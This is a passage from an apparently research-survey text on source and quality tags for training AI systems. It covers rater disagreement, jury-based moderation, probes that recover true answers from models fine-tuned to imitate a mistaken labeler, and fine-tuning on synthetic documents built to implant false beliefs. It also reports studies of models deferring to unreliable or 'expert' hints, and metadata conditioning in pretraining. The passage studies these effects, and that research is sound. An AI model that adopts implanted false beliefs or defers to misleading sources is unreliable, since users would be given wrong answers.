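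More labels from the same raters would only partly help. Barreto and colleagues bound the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on the whole population. The bound shrinks to zero as raters are added, but with a fixed number of raters it stays above zero however many labels each one gives. For a fixed budget, it is tightest with one label from each rater. But one label per rater isn't enough on its own, because it shows how opinion divides on each question but not which opinions go together in one person. Existing datasets include both many raters with few labels each and few raters with many labels each. After filtering, *One Adapts to Any* (2026) had 1,287 PRISM participants with about six conversations each, and 40 raters of Reddit summaries with about 3,750 labeled pairs each.

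### Raters who know less and raters who want something else

All these methods learn what a rater will choose, which can depend on both what the rater knows and what the rater likes. In the South African example, a rater who doesn't know who the president is and likes short answers will pick "Jacob Zuma". A rater who follows the news will pick Ramaphosa, perhaps despite disliking the warning. A tag such as "rater 17" covers both knowledge and preferences.

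*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides disagreement into noise, which comes from inattention, unclear instructions or mistakes, and signal, which comes from personal beliefs and experience. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds the possibility that the rater had no preference and clicked on something because the task required an answer.

Choices alone don't separate these causes. Suppose a model gives each rater a reliability factor βⱼ and a vector of tastes wⱼ, with choice probability σ(βⱼ · wⱼ · (φ − φ′)). Doubling βⱼ and halving wⱼ leaves every prediction the same, so a careless rater with strong tastes looks exactly like a careful rater with weak ones. A steady false belief is even harder to spot, because it is as consistent as a taste and ends up in wⱼ along with the rater's real tastes.

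A developer who wants the facts right might choose a political journalist's tag, but would also get the journalist's preferences about tone and length. Averaging over all raters dilutes any one person's taste, but it also lets people who don't know the answer outvote those who do.

Developers can distinguish the causes with extra evidence. They could show raters the same pair of replies twice to measure inattention. They could also tell a rater who the president is and ask again. If the choice changes, the original was an error, and if the rater still prefers the short reply, the choice had another cause.

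Where raters make errors, the ideal rater is well defined as someone who knows the relevant facts and reads both replies carefully. It even makes sense to ask what rater 17 would have chosen had they known who the president was. There is no such standard for taste, because even if every rater knew all the facts, some would still prefer blunt replies and others gentle ones. Defining the ideal as whatever people would agree on after long discussion is contentious, because people dispute whether they would ever agree and who should take part. A reward model asked to predict the "ideal rater's" choice therefore has to apply some taste, and the training data don't determine which.

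### Whose reward trains the policy

An assistant that serves one person can use that person's reward, but a company that releases one policy to everyone must first reduce many rewards to one. Liu and colleagues list an average, a subgroup's reward, personal rewards and a "robust aggregate" as possible targets. They treat the choice among them as an open problem that comes before the question of how to fit the model.

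Even "the average" is ambiguous, because it can mean a majority vote or an average of rewards. Suppose that 51% of raters prefer the first reply, with a reward difference of 1, and 49% prefer the second, with a difference of 3. The first reply wins the vote, but the second has the higher average reward, because 0.49 × 3 is more than 0.51 × 1. In a Bradley-Terry model, a large difference means only that a rater chooses consistently, which could reflect strong feelings or close attention. Averaging rewards therefore gives extra weight to careful raters as well as to those who care more, for whom it might seem fair.

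*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for moderating online comments in which the person deploying it explicitly chooses a panel of annotators, and the system predicts the panel's verdict. The dataset contains 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. When the researchers reduced the ratings to toxic or not, pairs of annotators disagreed 35.9% of the time.

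The model combines a representation of the comment with a learned vector for the annotator and vectors for the annotator's groups, such as gender, race and political affiliation. The deployer describes who should fill the jury's twelve seats, for example six women and six men. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median jury's verdict. Jurors are real annotators from the dataset, so the model was trained on labels from each of them. The deployer can also vary the jury with the comment, by adding women when a comment is about women's rights, or ask for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict.

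On comments that were not in the training data, the model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a pooled model and 0.81 for a version given only the annotators' groups. The pooled model was much less accurate for some groups than others, with an error of 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators. Modeling individuals cut these errors to 0.65 and 0.62. It also predicted the average verdict of ten annotators better than the pooled model did, with an error of 0.27 against 0.41. These figures measure how closely the predictions matched what annotators said, and it isn't clear how to measure whether a comment was really toxic.

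Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators from Reddit and Discord to design juries. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the dataset's mix of annotators, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. Their decisions differed from a standard classifier's 13.6% of the time, mostly on comments that annotators disagreed about more than usual.

Seven of the moderators said they gave a group more or less voice according to its relevant experience or knowledge, and six according to whether it had been marginalized or harmed. The first reason depends on some jurors recognizing an insult that others would miss, so it would no longer apply if everyone learned to recognize the insult. The second would still apply, because it concerns whose interests should count. Jury seats and rater tags can't give weight to a group's knowledge separately from its interests.

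The method also doesn't specify who should pick the jury. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a deployer could choose racist jurors, by accident or on purpose, and that a platform could blame the jury for decisions it doesn't want to defend. They propose that organizations publish the composition of their juries so that the people affected can object.

### Personal rewards or a common standard

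The first argument for personalizing is that a policy that knows its user can satisfy more people than one that doesn't, as the inequality above shows. A single standard isn't neutral, because it reflects whoever supplied most of the labels. This can disadvantage other groups, as the error rates for Black annotators show. There also seems to be little reason for one user to put up with another's taste in how long or formal a reply should be.

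There are also arguments against personalizing rewards. Barreto and colleagues show that when people agree, a model that distinguishes between them gains nothing and may need more data. A personal reward also learns a user's mistakes. Someone who believes that Zuma is still president of South Africa will give higher ratings to replies that agree, and a policy trained on that person's reward will learn to agree. Some decisions can't be personal, such as whether a moderator leaves a comment up for everyone or takes it down for everyone, so somebody has to choose a standard and answer for it. Personalizing also means storing a record of each person's tastes, and Gordon and colleagues warn that attackers might recover jurors' private attributes from such data.

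Much of this conflict would disappear if developers could tailor answers to each user's tastes while using the same facts for everyone. The user who likes short answers would then get "Cyril Ramaphosa" and no warning. This requires two tags instead of the one that current methods have. The knowledge tag would be set to the best-informed rater available, and the taste tag to the user.

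## Language models that learn which source to believe

A knowledge tag of that kind is useful only if the student associates it with true answers, rather than just with one labeler's way of answering. Preferences are a poor test of this because many have no correct answer, so researchers have tested language models on sums, exam questions and facts about people or invented chatbots. In some experiments the source tag is in the prompt when the model answers, as in the earlier sections. In others the tag appears only in the training text. Researchers then ask the model an untagged question on which its sources disagreed, and check which source its answer matches.

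### Knowledge that survives the wrong tag

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer truthfully or not depending on a name in the prompt. If the prompt contained "Alice", the training label was correct. If it contained "Bob", the label followed a rule that produces a plausible kind of mistake. For example, Bob accepts a sum if the first digit of the answer is one too high, so he agrees that 12 + 15 = 37. He also thinks a region's most populous city is its capital. The team wrote such rules for 12 sets of two-choice questions and trained eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each set separately, producing 96 "quirky" models.

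A user can get the truth from a quirky model by putting Alice in the prompt. Mallen and colleagues wanted to know whether a model prompted with Bob still works out the right answer internally before giving Bob's, or computes only Bob's.

They looked for the right answer with probes. A probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers one of its layers computes while producing an answer, and scores how likely a statement is to be true. The team trained probes on Alice's questions, where the right answer is also the answer the model is about to give, and tested them on Bob's, where the two differ. Because the two match in the training examples, a probe could learn to detect either one, much as a reporter trained on simple scenes could turn out to be a human simulator.

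The measure of success is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on the cutoff score chosen to separate "true" from "false".

As with PGR, the researchers measured how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling the probe closed. The floor was the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers from Bob's prompts, and the ceiling was the AUROC of a probe trained to predict the correct answers from Alice's prompts. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the researchers trained it on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's. It still recovered 75% of the gap, with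 an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

So most of the model's knowledge persists whichever tag is in the prompt. Probes on middle layers usually recovered the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes recovered what the model was about to output instead. This is consistent with the model first working out the truth and the tag then determining how the model uses it.

That is encouraging for source tags, because it means a student can learn to imitate a mistaken labeler without losing what it knows. It's weaker evidence about mistakes that every labeler makes, because the quirky models were also trained on correct labels under Alice's name, which rewarded them for computing the truth. If every labeler made Bob's mistakes, the labels wouldn't reward this, and the student would have only what it learned in pretraining to rely on. Training the probe also requires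 correct labels, though labels for easy questions are enough.

The results also varied by subject. On science questions, the best probe recovered only 40% of the gap in the harder test. On the datasets about capitals and authors, the models barely learned Bob's mistakes, so there was hardly a gap to recover.

### Two news sources that contradict each other

In the experiment with Alice and Bob, Alice was always right and the test prompts named one of them. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) instead used sources that were only partly reliable, and its test question didn't mention them. The researchers fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Each chatbot had one description from "TechNews" and a different one from "BusinessNews". For instance, TechNews might report that a chatbot answers in German, while BusinessNews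 reports that it replies with antonyms.

For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also contained descriptions with no source, which the researchers call demonstrations. Each demonstration agreed with one of the two news sources, and the researchers controlled how often it agreed with TechNews. They then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots do. The model had seen only the two conflicting reports about each of those.

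| Share of demonstrations that agree with TechNews | How often the model gave TechNews's description |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

No sentence in the training text ranks the two sources. To answer this way, the model had to learn from separate documents that one source usually matched the demonstrations, then apply that to chatbots that had no demonstrations. The 75% row is the most informative because a model that copied the frequencies would have followed TechNews three times in four, whereas the best policy is to follow it every time. GPT-3 came much closer to following it every time.

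TechNews was the more reliable source in every condition where reliability differed, and its name may also sound more authoritative on chatbots. The name seems to matter little, though. When the sources were equally reliable (last row), the model chose TechNews 60% of the time, with a standard deviation of 7 points over five training runs.

A more serious limit is that the model only had to state what each chatbot does, and knowing which source to believe didn't guarantee that it would act accordingly. Berglund and colleagues also tested whether it would behave as the reliable source described, for example by replying in German, and got inconclusive results. Even with no conflicting sources, GPT-3 performed the described task only 17% of the time after training on many paraphrases of each description.

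### Learning more from a source with a good record

A model might also learn more from new statements by a source that has been right before. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using source tags that were random strings and so had no prior meaning. They also gave each of 4,000 famous people a random string as an alias. A training statement might read "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the source tag and "xyz" is Cleopatra's alias. Other training examples were questions about the aliases with their answers, such as what xyz did (queen).

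In the first stage of training, statements with one tag always agreed with the answers to questions about the same alias, and statements with the other tag never did. For example, if a statement with the first tag linked xyz to Cleopatra, the answers about xyz were true of Cleopatra, but if a statement with the second tag linked abc to Socrates, the answers about abc were false of Socrates. The second stage contained only statements about new aliases, some with each tag. The researchers then asked questions about these new aliases and counted an answer as correct if it fitted the person in the statement.

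The model, a 2.8-billion-parameter member of the open Pythia family, was better at answering questions about aliases introduced with the reliable tag. The difference was small, but it persisted over 20 repetitions with fresh tags and aliases. The model made more use of the reliable tag's statements when answering, but it hadn't memorized them better, since it predicted both kinds of statement equally well during training. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because the model learned how much to learn from each source although the training procedure wasn't designed to teach it that.

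The experiments also varied how reliable the tags were. When a tag agreed with the answers half the time, the model correctly ignored it. When statements with the good tag were true 95% of the time and statements with the bad tag were false 95% of the time, the tag influenced the model more than whether a statement was true. The model relied more on the good tag's rare false statements than on the bad tag's rare true ones, even though the answers it trained on contradicted those false statements and supported the true ones. A model may therefore believe the mistakes of a labeler that is usually right.

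### How ordinary training can produce this

The second stage contained no questions, so the model got no reward there for treating the tags differently. Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer an explanation based on gradients. Training on a statement d moves the model's weights a small step ε in the direction that most reduces its loss L(d). The effect on the loss for a related question q is approximately

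change in L(q) ≈ −ε · ∇L(q) · ∇L(d)

where ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, and learning the statement also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, the model can memorize the statement without any effect on how it answers.

In the first stage, aligned gradients are harmless for the reliable tag, because its statements and answers agree. They are harmful for the unreliable tag, because each step that taught the model a statement would also push it toward wrong answers. Training could therefore produce weights where only the reliable tag's statements affect the answers. Because the tag is part of the text, the same may hold for new statements with these tags. The researchers measured the gradients before the model had trained on any of the new statements and found that they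 were better aligned for those with the reliable tag.

The cause of the alignment is less clear. According to earlier theory, training on small random batches favors weights that different batches would change in the same direction, and larger batches weaken this tendency. The effect did shrink as the researchers increased the batch size, and it nearly disappeared when each step used the whole dataset. But the model then also did worse on every kind of question, so the test doesn't establish the cause.

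Another possibility is that the model stores statements with the two tags in different places and learns to retrieve from only one of them. A simple version, in which the model recalls an alias's tag and then decides whether to trust it, looks unlikely because probes on the activations during answering failed to detect which tag had introduced the alias. One can also describe the model as learning that one tag means "it is true that" and the other "it is false that". *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both this experiment and the one with news sources in a similar way, suggesting that the model infers a source's reliability as the hypothesis that best explains its training data.

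When asked directly for the name behind an alias, though, the model did better with statements that carried a brand-new tag than with those that carried the reliable one. The researchers have no explanation for this, and the reliable tag did better when they trained on both stages' data at once. The two-stage experiment therefore shows that the model relies more on a source with a good record than on one with a bad record, but not that it relies more on a source with a good record than on a new one.

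The basic effect appeared in several other language models and in a small image classifier. In the language models, it grew with model size, starting from about a billion parameters. These experiments all used artificial data. Real training text has many tags of the same kind, such as the web address a document came from, but nobody controls how reliable they are.

### When the text states how reliable a source is

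Building up a source's record takes many examples. It would be much easier to describe the source in words and let the model draw the conclusion, but models often fail to, even when the description is blunt. In one test, *Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned a model on documents that each began with a notice that the document was synthetic and meant to implant a false belief. The training still made the model more likely to believe the false claim, though less so than without the notice. Yet the model easily recognized that such a document was false when asked directly whether it was trustworthy.

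The same thing happens when the notice is in the prompt. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave two small models exam questions with four options. The prompt added that an independent predictor was right with probability r, chose evenly among the wrong options otherwise, and had picked, say, option D on this question. This setup has an exact solution. If D is correct, the predictor names it with probability r, and if D is wrong, with probability (1 − r)/3. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of D, meaning log(p/(1 − p)), should therefore change by

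log(3r / (1 − r))

This is zero at r = 25%, where the predictor does no better than chance. It is negative below 25%, because the predictor choosing an option is then evidence against that option.

| Stated accuracy | Shift by Bayes' rule | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| 5% | −1.8 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| 25% | 0 | +1.6 | +2.7 |
| 50% | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.9 |
| 95% | +4.0 | +1.9 | +4.0 |
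| 100% | +∞ | +2.1 | +4.4 |

Without a hint, Qwen chose the target option 49% of the time. It chose that option 85% of the time when the hint came from a predictor no better than chance, and 79% of the time when the predictor was never right. Gemma's responses hardly depended on the predictor's accuracy. Qwen would have seemed perfectly calibrated if it had been tested only with a predictor that was 95% accurate.

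The models could use a hint against an option when it was worded directly. If the prompt said that a professor thought the answer was *not* D, the log-odds of D fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. The models also ranked sources sensibly by description. A professor's opinion raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by more than 3, the opinion of the user's dog by a little over 2, and that of "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" by 0.4. But the effects of the dog's and the malicious actor's opinions should be about zero or lower. A warning not to rely on a quoted suggestion reduced the suggestion's effect but didn't remove it.

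Guo and colleagues suggest that reward training could be responsible. If developers give a model a reward R for following a hint and penalize drift from the original model with weight β, the optimal model adds R/β to the hinted answer's log-odds, whoever gave the hint. They demonstrated this with a tiny transformer and two artificial sources, one informative and one useless. After they rewarded the transformer for following both, it shifted substantially toward the useless source's answers. It is unknown whether Qwen and Gemma got their habit this way, because their training records aren't public.

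Those two models are small. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested larger ones on harder questions, in English and four Indian languages. They added a sentence saying that a source with a given accuracy had chosen a particular wrong option. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without the sentence switched to that option. In another version, the sentence said only that "a subject expert" had chosen it.

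| Model | Right 20% of the time | Right 50% | Right 90% | "A subject expert" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% | 37.0% |

Gemma responded strongly to the number and Qwen not at all. GPT-5.4's low figures may not reflect good judgment. The English questions have up to ten options. If a source is right 90% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over nine wrong options, its choice of an option multiplies the odds of that option against any other by 81 (0.9 divided by 0.1/9). A model should then switch to the source's answer unless it was extremely sure of its own. GPT-5.4, which had to answer without reasoning first, was right on only 46% of questions, so it can't often have had good reason to be that sure. Ravikiran and Vohra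 say that their figures measure responsiveness and don't show how much trust would be right.

In the last column, all four models followed an unnamed expert more often than a source with a stated accuracy of 90%. This is harder to defend, because few experts could get 90% on these questions. The word "expert" apparently affects the models in a way that a number doesn't, which matters when choosing whether to tag sources with a description or a rating.

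Whether a model uses a source's stated accuracy also depends on the task. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a source's report of how often a coin lands heads and told them that the source's past reports were accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. They then showed the models sixteen new tosses. A careful reader would discount the less reliable source from the start and abandon its report if the tosses contradicted it. Of six models, only Qwen3-32B did both, though it had ignored the stated accuracy in the exam questions. When asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, Llama 3.1 8B kept to the reported rate whatever the sixteen tosses showed, but it revised the rate when asked about the next toss.

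### A record in the prompt

Showing a model evidence of a source's reliability works better than stating the reliability as a number. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026), six models read a log of two villagers' weekly forecasts of the river level. One villager had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10, no better than guessing. Every model rated a new river forecast as more credible when it came from the better forecaster, by 15 to 41 points on a 100-point scale.

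The test then moved to claims that couldn't be checked against the log. Each villager endorsed explanations of local events, such as a fever blamed on either conditions in the goat pens or the spirits of a burial ground. Five of the models used the villagers' forecasting records when judging natural causes, and the better forecaster's endorsement counted for 18 to 30 points more than the other's. For spiritual causes, it counted for at most 6 points more. This may be partly because the models gave spirits almost no credence to begin with. But the gap between natural and spiritual causes remained for four of the five when they answered as residents of a village where people believe spirits exist.

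Nobody can say how much a source's skill at forecasting rivers should count as evidence of its reliability about fevers, so these figures aren't errors. But they matter for the plan to ask a model for the best labeler's answer to questions nobody can check. The labeler's record will come from questions somebody could check, and the model may not apply that record to the uncheckable ones.

### Evidence about truth or a cue for a style of answer

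A source tag can affect a model's answer in two ways. The model may treat the tag as evidence, so that an answer becomes more probable because a reliable source gave it. Or the tag may change how the model answers without changing what it takes to be true, as a role does for an actor. The name Bob works in the second way, since it changes the output but probes still find the right answer inside the model.

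*Believe It or Not* includes a test in which the researchers marked documents as false and also trained the model to pretend that they were true. The false claims then had no effect on what the model said in its ordinary truthful character. Marking the documents as false had not achieved this on its own. If this result holds more widely, training a student to answer *as* a mistaken labeler is safer than training it on the same labels with a remark that the labeler is unreliable.

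Guan found that models can also mistake style for credibility. Six models rated meaningless, pseudo-profound New Age sentences after reading that either a scientist or a spiritual leader had said them. In an earlier study, people in 24 countries had rated the scientist more credible. The models rated the spiritual leader more credible in ten of twelve comparisons and tied the two speakers in the rest. When the same meaningless sentences used physics vocabulary, the models favored the scientist in ten of twelve comparisons. They seem to have rated how well the words suited the speaker. The study used only two sentences of each kind, too few to show how common this is.

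Results with real sources look similar. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, which answered numerical questions, read that one of 132 news sites had given a different figure, and answered again. How far the models changed their answers was almost unrelated to the site's reliability. The link with the site's popularity was about twice as strong, but still weak. Newer and larger models were no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones. Asking a model to rate the site's reliability before answering helped, so at least some of the problem is that models don't use what they know about sources unless prompted.

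*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) found that even a plain marker of hearsay has mixed effects. Jhang gave models a new piece of information, introduced either as something "you learned" or with "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 setups, the hearsay wording moved the model's probability 2 to 9 percentage points less, as one would expect if the model treats the wording as evidence. But in the setups where Jhang checked the direction, hearsay also moved the probability the wrong way more often, whereas discounting a source should only shrink its effect.

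Models treat source tags as evidence most clearly when fine-tuning data or a log in the prompt shows a source being right or wrong. Describing a source's reliability works much less consistently, and models can instead be swayed by the connotations of a word like "expert" or by a habit of accepting whatever answer the prompt suggests. This matters for an ideal labeler, who has no record and can only be described. In Guo and colleagues' test, a predictor with a stated accuracy of 100% is an ideal labeler whose answer is already in the prompt, so the model only has to repeat it. Qwen did so 96% of the time and Gemma 78%. Answering as a described ideal evaluator is a harder task, because the model has to work out that evaluator's answer for itself.

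## Quality tags compared with source tags in language models

Because models respond unevenly to descriptions of reliability, developers can instead put evidence of quality into the training data. One way is to have a judge grade every example, regardless of who produced it, and attach the grade as a quality tag. At test time, the user sets the tag to a high grade. The other way is to attach a source tag, which identifies who produced the example.

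Researchers have tried both quality tags and source tags on the web text that language models learn from. A page's address identifies its source, and a program can grade the page's quality. The labelers are the people who wrote the pages, and the label is always the next word.

### Marking text as good or bad

Web text contains insults, private information and sloppy code, and a model that imitates it well will produce all of these. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) looked for a way for models to learn from such text without imitating it. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of code. The researchers put a "good" marker before each one that passed a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest, then trained a model on all of the text. At test time, they started the model's text with the "good" marker.

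They used a different scorer for each of three tasks: a classifier of toxic comments, a detector of personal information such as phone numbers, and a program that checks whether Python code follows the standard style guide. The models were tiny by today's standards, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens (word fragments) of text.

Training with the tags cut the average toxicity score of the model's writing to 0.0011, from 0.0141 with ordinary training. The main alternative was filtering, which discards the worst documents and repeats the rest to fill the training budget. Filtering was always best or second best at reducing unwanted text in the model's output, and it beat the tags on code style. But on two of the three tasks it damaged general ability more than any other method, judging by how far the model's predictions diverged from GPT-3's. The tagged models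 roughly matched ordinary ones on language tests but were worse at writing working code.

Models trained with tags throughout leaked less personal information, scoring 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 when Korbak and colleagues introduced feedback halfway through training and 0.0023 when they introduced it for the last tenth. The tagged models also held up better when another language model wrote prompts designed to provoke bad output, although their scores were still getting worse after ten rounds.

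The scorer that set the tags also graded the results. If the toxicity classifier misses sarcastic insults, it marks them as good in training, the model learns to write them after the "good" marker, and the test counts them as successes. The experiment shows that a model can learn to write what a scorer rates as good, but not that the scorer is right. Toxicity ratings are contentious, since annotators in the jury-learning dataset disagreed more than a third of the time.

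Later safety work used a tag to mark text the model should avoid. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scattered a warning token through unsafe passages and left safe text unchanged. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure drops any continuation after which the model would expect the warning token. This applies the standard used to label the training text to the model's own drafts. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that models using this search were safest when a package of such measures began at the start of pretraining, while models using ordinary generation were safest when the measures began in the middle.

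### Tags that name a source

Source tags for language models are older than quality tags. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 gigabytes of text. They started each passage with a code for its source, such as Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg, Amazon reviews or one of 45 Reddit forums. Pages from the wider web also carried their full URLs.

A web address is a descriptive tag because it contains words and dates, and the model could interpret even invented ones. Given a made-up CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister, it wrote about Bush and Blair when the date was in 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018. The reviews also carried star ratings, which resemble quality tags but rate the product rather than the review. Asking for five stars therefore gets an enthusiastic review, but not necessarily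 a well-written or accurate one.

Keskar and colleagues also ran the model in reverse to estimate which source a sentence probably came from, using Bayes' rule with equal weight on every source:

p(source | text) ∝ p(text | source)

The model ranked Reddit's science forum among the top three sources for both "Global warming is a lie." and "Global warming is a real phenomenon." People argue about a claim in the same places where they assert it. Keskar and colleagues warn that the model doesn't distinguish true associations from false ones, so its attributions don't measure whether a claim is true.

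Source tags are now used at much larger scale. The report on *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), an open model with 11 billion active parameters, describes adding each document's type, language, domain and source to the start of its text during pretraining to make learning more efficient.

### Faster learning

A tag can help in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can help the model learn more from the same text, which should make the model better even when nobody sets the tag at test time. It can also let users get better output, but only when they set the tag. Researchers measure the first benefit by leaving the tag blank during the test.

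*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduces MeCo, a method that puts the website's name in front of each document for the first 90% of training and leaves it out for the last 10%, so that the model learns to work without it. With MeCo, a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the tags cut the data needed by a third. The method also helped at sizes from 600 million to 8 billion parameters and on three collections of web text, though the researchers ran each experiment only once. The last phase was essential, because a model that saw website names throughout training scored only 50.3% without them.

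Gao and colleagues then replaced every website name with a random string, and the model still averaged 56.7%. So a tag can speed up learning without meaning anything, as long as it shows which documents belong together. Short topic descriptions written by another language model worked about as well (56.6%). Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn which groups of documents deserve more weight. That would resemble the experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, in which models came to rely on random strings with a good record. Or the groups may just help the model organize what it reads, without it learning which groups are better.

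Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Steerable by Design* that an untagged model predicts a blend of its sources, so it must infer from the text so far whether the source is Wikipedia or Reddit. A tag makes this inference unnecessary. They also show that a tag reduces the lowest achievable loss from H(Y | C), the uncertainty about what comes next (Y) given the text so far (C), to H(Y | C, S), the uncertainty given both the text and the tag (S). The tag can improve prediction by at most this difference, which is the information it adds to the text. If the first sentence of a document already makes its source clear, the tag adds very little after that sentence.

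Better prediction of training text doesn't guarantee better answers, though. Gao and colleagues' tagged model predicted ordinary text less well than the model trained on 240 billion tokens, but matched it on the benchmarks.

### Fine and coarse quality scores

Two papers from the same group directly compared quality tags with web addresses, and their findings at first seem to disagree. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, May 2025) reported that only addresses sped up learning. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, November 2025) reported that quality scores could speed it up just as much.

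Both papers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Nine-tenths of the training text had tags. The table gives the November paper's average scores on nine benchmarks, with the tag left blank and five worked examples in each prompt.

| Tag during training | Possible values | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 46.7 |
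| Quality score, whole numbers | 3 | 46.6 |
| Quality score, tenths | 26 | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, from a fixed list | 576 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, in free wording | unlimited | 47.3 |
| Website name only | one per site | 47.2 |
| Full web address | one per page | 47.7 |

The quality scores come from a program that rates a page's educational value from 0 to 5. FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages whose score rounds to at least 3, so the whole-number scores are 3, 4 or 5. The May paper tested this coarse version. In November the researchers also kept the first decimal place, which gave values from 25 to 50 (ten times the score), and this finer version helped.

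The two papers don't conflict. The November paper's result for whole-number scores matches the May paper's result for quality scores on all nine benchmarks, so it is evidently the same result reported again. The May paper showed that three grades are too few to speed up learning on pages that had already passed a quality filter. Its broader claim that quality scores don't help was too strong.

A model trained with either the finer quality scores or full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Full addresses gave slightly better final results, perhaps partly because the end of an address often summarizes the page and so indicates its topic more than its source. The website name alone, which is closer to a pure source tag, did about as well as the finer quality scores. Using full addresses and the finer scores together helped early in training,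 but the final model was no better than one trained without tags.

*Beyond URLs* concludes that tags must be fine-grained to speed up learning. This fits each pair of rows in the table, but the number of values can't be the whole explanation, since 26 grades of quality helped and 576 combinations of topic and format did not. In another experiment, the researchers put the same five new tokens in front of nearly every document, so the tag carried no information about the document. The average still rose to 47.1, an increase two-thirds as large as the one from the finer quality scores. The model had apparently learned to use the extra tokens, because its attention to them differed between good and bad documents. Training a model on the same text with the scores assigned at random, a shuffled-tag control, would show how much of the gain depends on what the scores mean.

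Coarse scores were also useful when the researchers put the tag after the document, so that the model had to predict the score instead of reading it. Whole-number scores raised the average to 47.1, and finer ones raised it only to 46.8. Predicting the exact score seems to have taken up capacity that the model could have used for other things.

All these gains are small and depend on how the test is done. In the May paper, the advantage of addresses nearly vanished when the prompt contained no worked examples (46.9 against 46.7). Repeating MeCo's two-phase recipe in the same paper gave no improvement over ordinary training, possibly because the data, models and test software were different.

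### Better output when somebody sets the tag

Adding a favorable tag at test time helps in nearly every experiment on it. Gao and colleagues made up a suitable web address for each benchmark, such as one for a fact-quiz website, and put it before the questions. The MeCo model's average score rose from 56.7% to 57.2%, while an ordinary model's hardly changed. The choice of website mattered more when the prompt contained no worked examples. On a common-sense test, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, and 60.9% with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site.

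The same model also wrote less toxic text when the researchers gave it Wikipedia's address, as measured by the classifier that Korbak and colleagues had used. The source tag therefore served the same purpose as a quality tag, although no one had graded the training text. This worked because whoever chose the tag already knew that Wikipedia is politer than most of the web.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* measured this second benefit for all three kinds of tag:

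| Tag | Left blank | Set to a favorable value |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | 47.8 | 48.3 |
| Topic and format | 46.7 | 47.5 |
| Quality score (whole numbers) | 46.6 | 47.0 |

Topics and coarse quality scores both improved the output, although neither had helped learning. The researchers chose an address and a topic by hand to suit each benchmark but always set the quality tag to 5, the top grade in the training data, so a quality tag takes less work to use.

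A favorable tag can also be too strong. The researchers exaggerated the tag's effect on each word, and moderate exaggeration improved the text according to GPT-4o, which acted as judge. But when they set the tag for a personal fashion blog to four times its normal strength, it changed the facts as well as the type of text, and the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because he wore too much jewelry.

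Source tags have their full effect only if they are in the training data. *MAPLE* (2026) tested models trained on news with questions whose answers depend on the country. Models pretrained with each article's source did modestly but consistently better than models given the source only at test time. Most of the information probably came from the web address.

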